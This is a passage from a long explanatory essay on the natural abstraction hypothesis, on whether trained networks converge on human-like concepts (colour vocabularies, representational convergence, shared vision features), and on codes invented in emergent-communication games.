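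Even at exactly 2 bits, the theorem fixes only the content of the message. Two binary units have four settings, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them to the four colours. These are two of the 24:

| Colour | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 00 | 00 |
| Yellow | 01 | 11 |
| Blue | 10 | 10 |
| Green | 11 | 01 |

In code A, the first unit is 0 for warm colours and 1 for cool ones. In code B, the colour is warm if the two units match and cool if they differ, so no weighted sum of the units can separate warm from cool. Eight of the 24 codes encode warm and cool this way. None of the 24 has a unit that represents red alone, because each unit must be on for exactly two colours.

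The problem grows quickly with the number of properties. If the patches also shared one of four materials, the natural latent would be the combination of colour and material, which has 16 values. There are about 21 trillion ways to encode those values in four binary units. Only 3,456 of them put the colour on two units and the material on the other two. Training does not pick codes at random, so these numbers don't predict what a network will do. But if networks do keep colour and material apart, something other than the theorem must explain why.

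Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same criticism of the whole programme in 2023. People who hope that machines will share our abstractions mean that translating between a machine's abstractions and ours will be fairly easy. Mutual information can't express that because it ignores how information is encoded, as encrypted messages show. They also pointed out that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. Wentworth fully accepted the point about encoding and said it had been the main focus of the previous month's work.

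### Do channels form only where they pay?

The first step of the argument, that long channels are hard to produce, fails if mutual information is the measure, as Jenner's counterexample of an invertible random network showed. A commenter on the scarce-channels essay argued that an untrained transformer is closer to a system in which every part sends small amounts of random information to many others, and asked what would follow if so. Wentworth answered that reusable parts would then be hard to produce. Training would produce a part that does the same job in many settings only if something similar kept happening across those settings. That would be a reason to expect recognisable components, but it wouldn't tell us much about the messages between them.

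The same commenter brought up the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains a small subnetwork close to a good solution and that training mostly clears away the rest. This would mean useful channels exist from the start. Wentworth replied that a subnetwork is very different from an information channel. The essay doesn't define "channel" precisely enough to settle the disagreement.

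Channels that are hard to form could still carry useless messages if they form alongside useful ones. In Wentworth's biological example, an organism evolves neurons to transmit one particular signal, and the neurons then transmit plenty of other information too. A worse possibility is that some part of the system detects which channel training is strengthening and attaches to it. Wentworth proposed asking whether an unintended channel tends to weaken as the intended one strengthens. If it does, training should not select for it. But Wentworth did not know how to make this measurable. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, suggested that whatever makes intended channels hard to form should also make it rare for unintended ones to form alongside them.

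Bushnaq was more sceptical of the third step, in which channels link separate points of contact between the network and the world. In most networks the whole input enters in parallel, and training can combine any two inputs by changing two parameters. The only other point of contact is the output. The one prominent exception Bushnaq could think of was convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first.

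If Bushnaq is right, few messages have to travel far between inputs, and most go from the input to the output. Their content then depends on what the network has to output. Similarly, in the information bottleneck, the choice of target determines whether the best code matches a human concept. Predicting one part of the world from another, as in the example of the painted wall, is a favourable case. An arbitrary list of 26 playing cards has no natural latent of this kind for a network to learn.

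### Do distant parts of the world share only summaries?

How much information the parts of a system share depends on how we divide it into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so that the position of either reveals which side the other is on. Physicists could equally well describe the same two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these two quantities need not share any information.

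Wentworth replied that the world strongly favours some divisions, because causes act locally. It makes little sense to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses won't present the world in that form. Jenner was unconvinced, since describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable and involves all of them at once. Images and text reach a network already divided into pixels and tokens, but the network can recombine these in its first layer, so the theory has to assume that the original division is still the relevant one.

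Even with a fixed division, a natural latent may not exist. Three flips of a coin with unknown bias don't have one. The flips are independent given the bias, but the bias can't be determined from a single flip, so it isn't redundant, and no other variable meets both conditions. With 1,000 flips in two groups of 500, the bias can be estimated well from either group, so it is approximately natural. For two observations, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is always equal in both and accounts for everything they have in common.

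Partial correlations break this condition. For example, the brightness of one patch of a photograph may roughly predict the brightness of another. A mediator has to account for that correlation, but neither patch determines the mediator, so there is no exact natural latent. The smallest sufficient message still exists in such cases, but there is no longer a guarantee that another mind's model contains the same variable. Photographs and text presumably contain many partial correlations, and we would need experiments to find out how often approximate natural latents exist in them.

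### Are human concepts natural latents?

The last step connects these summaries to human concepts. LessWrong's page *Natural Abstraction* makes the strongest claim, that the low-dimensional summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use. Wentworth's slides make the weaker claim that most human concepts are such summaries. The conjecture about bottlenecks also requires the converse, that most such summaries are human concepts, which doesn't follow from either claim.

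Some natural latents would not match any concept people already have. If every patch of a photograph contained a faint pattern that identified the camera model, the patches would share that information, and transmitting it would help a network predict one patch from another. People looking at the photograph would not notice the pattern. They might learn to recognize it with training, in which case it would count as interpretable under the broader definition.

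Everyday concepts also fit the two conditions less neatly than temperature does. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not redundant across a dog's atoms. When a reader raised this problem, the reply conceded that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. The obvious weaker condition, that you can still recognise the dog after removing any one atom, is too weak, because you could remove far more atoms and still recognise it.

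The theory does better if each observation is a large random group of dogs. Whatever dogs have in common is then approximately natural, because you can estimate it from either group. But this includes the typical dog genome, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, and people used the concept "dog" for thousands of years without knowing any of it. A person's concept can therefore be at most a small part of the natural latent, or a way of referring to it, and a network might keep a different part.

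The translation guarantee also requires people and networks to assign the same probabilities to the observations, which they may not do. A network that predicts images or text better than people can does not meet this condition. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth has acknowledged that it does not always tolerate small disagreements about the observations. There are partial ways around this, including a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs.

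*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) disputes the last step on different grounds. It attributes shared concepts mainly to similarities between the minds that share them, such as having the same senses, limits and goals. Its main example is a game on a 6 by 6 board of black and white pixels, in which an agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for a white rim and a black square in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". An agent with plenty of memory might form none of these concepts, since it could store the right move for each pixel separately.

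Wentworth replied that minds with different senses can still converge on the same abstractions if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they developed concepts for both once these became useful. Different goals shouldn't prevent convergence either, if those goals require general abilities. Wentworth said that a failure to converge under different goals would be one of the clearest results that could prove the hypothesis wrong. A narrower agent would use only some of the natural abstractions.

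The pixel game is a thought experiment, and people can easily understand all four of its concepts. It therefore counts more against the idea that all agents form the same concepts than against the idea that those concepts are interpretable. But Wentworth's reply also limits the argument. Many networks have one narrow task, and the hypothesis predicts only that these networks will use some subset of the natural abstractions, which might overlap very little with the subset that people use.

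### The theory since 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that intuition and examples gave substantial evidence for many of the programme's claims, but they advised readers not to treat the theorems as significant support. In particular, no theorem showed that training or evolution would lead a system to use natural abstractions, which the fifth step of the argument requires. They also worried that the programme had produced no major experiments, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. Wentworth answered that the priority was to find the right theory quickly, and that small unpublished experiments had been enough for that.

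Two months later, Wentworth proposed a replacement for the Telephone theorem in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023). The later theorems about natural latents deal with the complaint about infinite limits, because they apply to as few as two observations and have explicit error bounds. They still concern which information a latent contains, so the complaint about encoding stands. Wentworth and Lorell say that whether different minds converge on natural latents "wasn't the main focus". They give intuitive reasons to expect convergence, but not the theorem about training that would be needed to establish it.

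In a later review, Jenner stood by the critique and noted that researchers were discussing natural abstractions much less than before. Another reviewer wanted the programme to draw on learning theory, since a claim about what all minds learn should account for how many examples and how much computation the learning requires. Wentworth plans to finish the theory before applying it. When asked in 2025 about uses in AI safety, Wentworth said that anyone trying to apply natural latents directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused".

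## Whether compression and convergence select human concepts

Colour words can help test whether efficient summaries match human concepts. People can tell apart far more colours than they have common words for, and some languages have only three colour words. Naming a colour therefore compresses what a person sees into very little information. If efficiency selects human concepts, the most efficient ways to divide up colours should resemble the ways languages divide them.

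### Colour words

For the World Color Survey, researchers showed 330 coloured chips to speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies and asked them to name each one. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) compared these vocabularies with optimal ones in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. They treated naming as a game in which a speaker names a colour they have in mind and a listener works out from the word what the speaker meant. Since people can't reliably distinguish very similar colours, the speaker's meaning M is a narrow probability distribution centred on one chip, in a colour space designed to match human perception.

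A vocabulary's complexity is I(M;W), the number of bits that the word W carries about the intended meaning M. Its accuracy is I(W;Y), the number of bits that the word gives the listener about the colour Y. Optimising the IB objective gives the vocabulary with the best trade-off between complexity and accuracy for each value of β.

All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, falling short by about 0.18 bits on average. Their vocabularies also resembled the optimal ones. On a dissimilarity scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated), the average distance between a language and its optimal counterpart was 0.18, compared with 0.47 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting colour words. Changing β alone produced counterparts for languages with few colour words and for languages with many. Researchers have since applied the same method to other parts of language. *Computational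 Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists systems of grammatical person, words like "this" and "that", and markers of tense.

These results support the conjecture, but the calculation assumes human perception because its colour space comes from human vision. Zaslavsky and colleagues also used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each colour, although they checked the results on languages left out of the estimate. They showed that human vocabularies are efficient given how humans see colour. A different vocabulary would be optimal for a network that judged the similarity of colours differently.

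### Efficient vocabularies that no language uses

Even with human perception built in, efficiency leaves a lot of freedom. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies of three to ten words each. They picked a random chip as the best example of each word and made the word less likely to be used the further a colour was from that chip. They kept only vocabularies as complex as those in the survey, which range from 0.84 to 2.65 bits. (Identifying one of 330 equally likely chips would take 8.4 bits.)

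All the artificial vocabularies were highly efficient and tended to be more efficient than the human ones. 38% of them did not closely resemble any surveyed language, and as a group these were also more efficient than the human languages. A network that had to encode colours efficiently could easily end up with a code that no known language uses.

The 38% figure depends on how Carlsson and colleagues generated vocabularies and on their cut-off, which they took from a few examples that looked clearly different. Some of the human languages' inefficiency may also be noise, since the survey data average over speakers who sometimes disagree. But the main finding requires only that many efficient vocabularies look unlike human ones, which is clearly the case, so it doesn't depend on an exact percentage or a large gap in efficiency.

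These vocabularies would still be easy to learn. Each word covers a compact region of human colour space, so a person shown some examples could probably apply it to new chips. The experiment counts against the claim that efficient codes match concepts people already have, but not against the broader claim that people could learn such codes.

### How networks arrive at human-like colour words

Carlsson and colleagues then looked for a process that would favour the human-like vocabularies. They used generations of paired small neural networks, a speaker and a listener. Each new speaker learned from 300 colour-name pairs produced by the previous speaker, and the new listener learned from the new speaker. The two then played a game in which the speaker named a chip and the listener guessed which chip it was. The closer the guess, the more reward both received. The speaker then named a fresh sample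 of chips for the next generation to learn from, and the cycle repeated for up to 250 generations.

When the process started from each of the 302 vocabularies that did not resemble any human language, the average dissimilarity to the nearest surveyed language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, below the 0.29 cut-off that had separated the two groups. Efficiency rose slightly.

Learning from the previous generation and playing the game both mattered. When networks only learned, their vocabularies became too simple, and about 6% collapsed into one word covering all colours. When networks only played the game, their vocabularies became more complex than any in the survey. When networks did both, most of their three-word vocabularies resembled those of real languages, which differ from the three-word vocabulary that is optimal under the IB objective.

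Carlsson and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with networks that communicated about colours within a single generation. In one, the vocabularies were efficient but did not always resemble human ones. In another, they did resemble human ones, but the researchers had trained the networks on an objective based on the information bottleneck.

The two halves of an ordinary network, before and after a bottleneck, are in much the same position as the networks that only played the game. Training adjusts both halves together for joint success, and no new learner ever has to pick up their code from a limited set of examples. If human categories are shaped partly by newcomers having to learn them, the code at a bottleneck normally lacks that pressure.

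Communication can pull networks away from human meanings. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on colour names chosen by English speakers. The networks then played a game in which the speaking network had to pick out one colour from three. The table gives the share of games they won, the convexity of their colour words (how completely each word fills the region it spans) and their drift (how far the centre of each word's meaning had moved from the human one). Drift is measured in a colour space where black and white are 100 units apart.

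| Training | Games won | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human names only | 87% | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Plus games with 1 listener | 94% | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Plus games with 30 listeners | 92% | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| Plus games with 30 listeners and many extra examples of rare words | 93% | 0.26 | 27.7 |
| People | – | 0.32 | – |

The games made the networks better at communicating but moved their words a long way from the English meanings. Playing with 30 listeners brought the convexity of the categories close to the human value, but drift increased, so checking only for a human-like shape would have missed that the categories had moved. Extra examples of rare words during the first stage of training reduced drift, so the networks kept more of the English meanings when they had learned them more thoroughly.

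### Categories in language models

Colour is an unusually simple domain, with only three dimensions. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for everyday categories such as furniture and birds. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. Participants had also rated how typical each item was of its category, with a robin, for example, rated a more typical bird than a bat. Shani and colleagues then took each item's activations in more than 40 language models and used the standard k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories.

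The clusters matched the human categories fairly well. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers on adjusted mutual information, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest score mentioned was 0.60 for BERT-large, a 2018-era model with 340 million parameters, and some much larger models did worse. Older methods that assign each word a fixed list of numbers did about as well as modern models, so much of the agreement seems to come from simple patterns of which words occur together. People wrote the text and chose the words, so we should expect some agreement whether or not compression favours human concepts.

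Agreement on typicality was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model represented typicality the same way, its activations for "bird" would be closer to those for "robin" than to those for "penguin". The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best tended to do worse on typicality. A network can therefore represent something like the category "bird" without matching human judgments of which birds are typical.

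Shani and colleagues also found that the models' clusters were more efficient than the human categories. Their score, for which lower is better, is

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category)

where I(X;C) is the number of bits that the category C gives about which item X is. The squared distances measure how much detail the categories lose. Every model's clusters had lower scores than the human categories, and the paper concludes that models compress aggressively while people keep richer, less efficient concepts.

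The measure gives the models an advantage, though. It uses squared distances between activations, and k-means chooses clusters to minimise those distances, whereas human categories such as "furniture" didn't form that way. The score also adds bits to squared distances with β fixed at 1, although there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Unlike the IB objective, it has no outside target, so it doesn't measure whether a category keeps the information that people need. The scores did not correlate with the models' performance on a general knowledge test.

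Human categories look nearly optimal in Zaslavsky and colleagues' study of colours but inefficient in Shani and colleagues' study of models, partly because the two studies measured lost detail differently. The first measured it in a space built from human perception, and the second measured it among the models' own activations. Neither result shows that human categories are efficient or inefficient in general. Shani and colleagues also produced their clusters with an algorithm they applied afterwards, so their experiment shows how models arrange words, but not what the models would send through a narrow bottleneck.

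### Do different networks converge?

If many networks independently learned the same representations, this would suggest that the representations reflect the world rather than accidents of training. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences, and the real objects are the world that produced them.

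"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training tends to favour simple solutions, which makes networks more likely to reach similar ones.

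To test the idea, Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image, they listed the other images with the most similar activations. They did the same for each caption and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

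A later replication used 1,024 pairs and lists of ten neighbours, so two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 when one layer is compared with another. A score of 0.16 means that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours match, compared with 0.1 by chance, so the overlap is real but most of the neighbours still differ.

The hypothesis also has a mathematical version. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. Under some idealised conditions, the best network represents them with lists of numbers f(a) and f(b) whose similarity is

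f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If every event in the world has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, then any two images occur together with the same probability as the two matching sentences. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same similarities.

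Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious image. Huh and colleagues, who give this example, acknowledge that two networks can't converge fully if they receive different information. They found that more detailed captions increased the overlap.

Their best evidence about human concepts again involves colour. They arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and compared this with the arrangement that language models learn from text. Both resembled the layout of human colour perception. The language models were trained only on text, but the people who wrote that text had seen colours.

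Even if networks converged perfectly on the same similarities between inputs, they could still encode those inputs differently, because rotating all of a network's activations together leaves the similarities unchanged. However, Huh and colleagues cite research that found individual neurons responding to the same patterns in several vision models, so networks don't always differ in this way.

### What remains after corrections

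Several 2026 papers question how much networks converge. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons larger networks can appear more similar than they are. Some measures compare all the similarities between inputs at once, and these give two unrelated networks a higher score if the networks have more activations per layer. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

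Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then counting only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one widely used overall measure, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the original. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance and similarity are linked only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

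Agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the inputs in each network using the set of links with the shortest total length, so that the links spanned the whole arrangement. More capable networks shared more of these links, even after the same correction for chance. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened. Networks therefore seem to be much more similar in which inputs they relate than in how closely they relate them.

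This pattern fits what Shani and colleagues found in language models. A network that puts birds near other birds can reproduce the category, but typicality depends on how close each bird is to the others. If only the neighbours are shared, networks should recover the rough outlines of human concepts more reliably than the internal structure of those concepts.

Others object to the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic account unmotivated. One of its arguments is that a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. The nearest-neighbour results held up when the captions were shuffled, which is a good check against chance correlations but can't show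 whether the remaining agreement comes from the world or from something else the networks have in common. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found some support for the hypothesis in networks that predict how an environment will change, but also that architecture limits the convergence.

### Which shared features can people recognise?

The measures above show how much networks agree, but not what they agree about. To find out, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, 2026) gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and recorded how similar each model's activations were for every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score of zero or more, and might, for example, give high scores to photographs of food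 and low scores to everything else.

Each dimension's universality score measures how well it matched its best counterpart in every other model, averaged across those models and corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the analysis on one model typically matched at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models.

For each of 1,059 dimensions, people then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest scores and judged whether these had a concept in common, looked alike, or both. Raters found no pattern in 78% of the dimensions least shared between networks. Among the most shared, only 4% had no pattern, and 80% involved a recognisable concept. This is some of the best evidence that people can understand the dimensions networks have in common.

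But the unshared dimensions mattered just as much to the models' similarity structure. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the similarities. The loss had almost no correlation (0.01) with how widely shared the dimension was. A bottleneck that preserved these similarities as well as possible would therefore be no more likely to keep the readable dimensions than the others. A bottleneck trained for a particular task might still favor the readable ones, because a dimension can affect similarities without affecting the model's answers.

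The method may also make shared, readable features look unshared and unreadable, because it can't separate features in superposition, whose directions overlap. Two models might contain the same pair of readable features, but the analysis could mix them differently in each. The 78% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a model people could never understand.

The results don't fit the Platonic hypothesis neatly either. Larger models did not have more widely shared dimensions, and neither did models that were better at recognising images. Architecture had no clear effect. In one group of networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least widely shared. In a separate group, a network trained only on faces had less widely shared dimensions than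 networks trained on varied objects.

Similarity to biological vision was a much better predictor of how widely a model's dimensions were shared. Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in the part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out (0.76). When researchers trained nine models further to match human judgements of similarity, eight of them also became more like the other models.

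### The world or the training?

This link with human vision could exist because the world has a natural structure that brains and networks both discover, or because people have built networks that resemble themselves. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue for something closer to the second explanation. An Umwelt is the part of the world that an organism can sense and has reason to care about. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but it can't see red. They think a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not have human representations.

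By this account, systems develop similar representations where their senses, goals and experience overlap. Vision models learn mostly from colour photographs that people took of human surroundings, and many learn to recognise categories that people named. Researchers also borrowed parts of the networks' design from ideas about the brain. Huh and colleagues raised a similar concern, noting that researchers often want AI systems to reason and perform as people do. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their models suit tasks people find useful and that their photographs show everyday objects.

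Bosch and colleagues support their view with evidence that systems often differ in systematic ways. Many vision models, for instance, rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. If systems differed only in how close they were to a single best representation, their differences should look more like random error. The examples from animals are less decisive, because animals with different senses also receive different information, and Huh and colleagues already accept that this limits convergence. Both sides could agree that some representations are shared, but they disagree about how many, and about whether those would still appear in systems with very different training.

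Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing ordinary vision models with capable networks that had much less human input, such as networks trained on data from other senses or for purposes that people don't have. If those networks also converged on dimensions that people could interpret, the case for natural abstractions would be much stronger. Existing results give more reason to expect human concepts in networks trained on human photographs and text than in networks trained on data such as protein structures.

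### Concepts from self-play

AlphaZero comes closer to such a test. It learned chess only by playing itself, so its concepts of good play couldn't have come from human players, although people invented the rules. Schut and colleagues concluded from its activations that it may encode knowledge that human players lack. The four grandmasters they taught all got better at solving positions that illustrate its concepts.

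The outcome resembles the efficient colour vocabularies that no language uses. Without human examples, AlphaZero arrived at distinctions that people had not made, but that at least some people could learn. This suggests that a search for familiar concepts can miss others that are teachable. A researcher who tested AlphaZero's activations only for ideas from chess textbooks would not have found these.

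Still, AlphaZero's concepts did not have to pass through a narrow boundary. The grandmasters also studied only concepts that the researchers could extract and turn into lessons, so we can't infer from their success what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

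## Codes that networks invent for a narrow channel

Researchers in emergent communication study what networks do with much less room for concepts than AlphaZero had. They train two separate networks, a sender and a receiver, on a task the two can only solve together, and let them share only short messages. We know exactly where the boundary is and how many bits can cross it, which is rarely true inside a single network. The messages mean nothing at first, so any meaning they acquire comes from training. The networks that invented colour words are one example of this setup.

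In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications from the field and cautioned that networks encouraged to communicate do not automatically develop a language with the characteristics of a human one. Much of the research since 2018 has examined which extra conditions produce those characteristics.

### The referential game

Most of these experiments use some version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In the version that Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied, each round has four steps:

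1. A program picks photographs of two different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and marks one as the target.
2. The sender sees both photographs, knows which is the target, and sends one of 100 symbols.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and guesses which is the target.
4. If the guess is right, both networks get a reward, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely.

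A symbol chosen from a set of 100 carries at most 6.6 bits. The photographs covered 463 kinds of object, so the sender could not give each kind its own symbol. People in its place would probably use the symbols for broader categories, such as animals and tools.

In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees no candidates and has to rebuild the input from the message alone. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats referential and reconstruction games as ends of a spectrum. The referential game gets closer to reconstruction as the number of candidates grows.

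### Messages about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni's best pair of networks identified the target in new photographs 100% of the time. When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, which contains no objects to name, the networks still scored 95%, where guessing would score 50%. In more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other image became the target. This suggests that the symbols expressed comparisons between the two images, such as "the one with more of this", rather than naming their contents.

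In a harder version of the game, the sender and the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so they could not rely on the details of a single picture. Networks trained this way still scored 87% when tested on noise.

The two networks also learned to represent photographs in nearly the same way. Their similarity judgements had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the vision network that supplied their input. Two photographs of avocados that were close together in the input ended up far apart in the two networks' representations, and photographs of a cabin in a field and of a telephone ended up close together. Agreement between networks that trained together is therefore weak evidence of human concepts.

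Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with 2 to 1,000 symbols. Even a one-bit channel did not lead the sender to name objects. But one bit is enough to pick out one of two pictures, so the game never required names.

*Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) describes the risk that networks will fall back on hashes, or arbitrary fingerprints of images. One way to discourage this is to change what both networks see. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), one pair of networks used 1,068 different messages for 3,000 objects. Changing the networks' viewpoints to make an object's absolute location less useful reduced the number of messages to eight, and these mainly described colour. The argument from natural latents would predict something like this, because both networks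 can still see colour.

### Why the choice of game matters

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that the noise result holds beyond a single experiment. Suppose the sender has four messages and uses each for a quarter of all images, and that the program picks the two candidates independently. If the candidates have different messages, a receiver that has learned the code gets the answer right. If they share a message, which happens a quarter of the time, the receiver has to guess. It is therefore right 7/8 of the time, whichever images share a message, so a code that groups beavers with bayonets does as well as one that groups beavers with otters.

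In general, the best code for two candidates is the one that minimises

Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is how often the sender uses message m. The formula rewards using all messages equally and ignores what they stand for.

In the reconstruction game, the receiver's best response to a message is the average of all the inputs that share it. The expected error is then

Σ P(m) Var(X | m)

which is the average spread of the inputs X that share a message. The best code has to group similar inputs together. The proof assumes that the receiver can compute any function, and it defines similarity as distance between inputs. Two photographs can be close pixel by pixel and show different things, so even this code matches human categories only if the distance does.

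Ben Zion and colleagues tested both games on images of coloured shapes, using messages of four symbols from an alphabet of ten. Inputs that shared a message varied 48% less than they would if shuffled among the messages in the reconstruction game, and 18% less in the referential game, which had 41 candidates. Training on the referential game therefore did not produce completely arbitrary codes, although the proof allows them. Those codes picked out the target 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the codes from the reconstruction game, even though the reconstruction codes were more meaningful.

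### Codes made of parts

For long messages to be readable, a code that groups similar inputs under one message should also be compositional. In a compositional code, parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning and keep that meaning in other messages. "Red circle" is compositional because "red" means the same in "red square". In a holistic code, each message stands for a whole combination, as with the numbered sculptures of the Customer and the Artist, so a reader has to look up every message separately.

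*Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five colours and five shapes. A holistic code has to distinguish 25 combinations, which takes 5 bits. A compositional code needs 3 bits for the colour and 3 for the shape, or 6 in total. It therefore uses more of the channel, but it saves memory because it needs only 10 dictionary entries instead of 25.

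Topographic similarity, one measure of this property, is the correlation between how much two inputs differ and how much their messages differ. In the experiment with coloured shapes, it was 0.34 for the reconstruction game and 0.09 for the referential game. Another measure, positional disentanglement, is how much more each position in a message reveals about one property of the input than about any other. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each position reveals information about only one property. Both measures depend on properties that the researchers chose, so a perfectly systematic code made of unfamiliar parts would still score badly.

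Resnick and colleagues expected networks to invent compositional codes when the channel had enough bits for such a code but the networks had too little memory to learn every combination. Their inputs had six properties with ten values each, which makes a million combinations. Numbering them all takes 20 bits, while a compositional code takes 24 because each property needs 4.

The researchers trained networks of many sizes with channels of 19 to 25 bits and found only the lower end of the expected range. No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. Some of the larger networks succeeded with fewer than 24 bits, which requires a code that is not fully compositional. With 24 bits, even fairly small networks could learn a perfectly compositional code. The researchers expected the largest networks to memorise combinations instead, but this rarely happened. The results below 24 bits are awkward for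 the conjecture, because narrowing the channel rules out the readable code before it makes the task impossible.

### Room that costs nothing

The argument from natural abstractions depends on training keeping channels as small as possible. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found a counterexample in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*. Their sender network had to identify one of 1,000 inputs with a message of up to 30 symbols. The most common input came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks gave the most common inputs the longest messages, often the full 30 symbols, whereas human languages tend to use short words for common things.

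Long messages are easier for untrained receivers to tell apart, and the sender was not penalized for length. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for long messages, common inputs got shorter ones, as in human language. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that later researchers also recovered this pattern by building in biases that imitate human effort. The long messages carried no more information about the input than short ones could have, but they show that networks will use extra length when it is not penalized.

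### Numbers without numerals

A code can transmit a human concept precisely and still have no readable structure. Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026), in *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, gave a sender images of one to five dots. The receiver had to find the image with the same number of dots, which could be arranged differently. The researchers kept the total black area within the same narrow range for every number so that the networks could not simply measure that area instead of representing the number. With messages of five symbols, the receiver was right about 95% of the time.

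The networks had learned to communicate number, a human concept, but each number had its own unrelated message. When given more than five dots, the sender typically reused the message for five. Training on numbers up to 20 gave similar results. Mihai and colleagues point out that numbers are a hard case because they have no obvious parts, whereas a red circle has a colour and a shape. Someone could still read this code with a five-entry dictionary, but a dictionary for a large code of unrelated messages would be much harder to compile.

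### What makes compositional codes reliable

In Kaszyński (2026), *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, senders watched videos of balls rolling down a ramp and bouncing. The balls differed in elasticity and friction, with five levels of each. A receiver got messages about two balls and had to say which was more elastic and which had more friction. Each sender sent two symbols from an alphabet of five, so it could use one symbol for each property, but the rules didn't require this.

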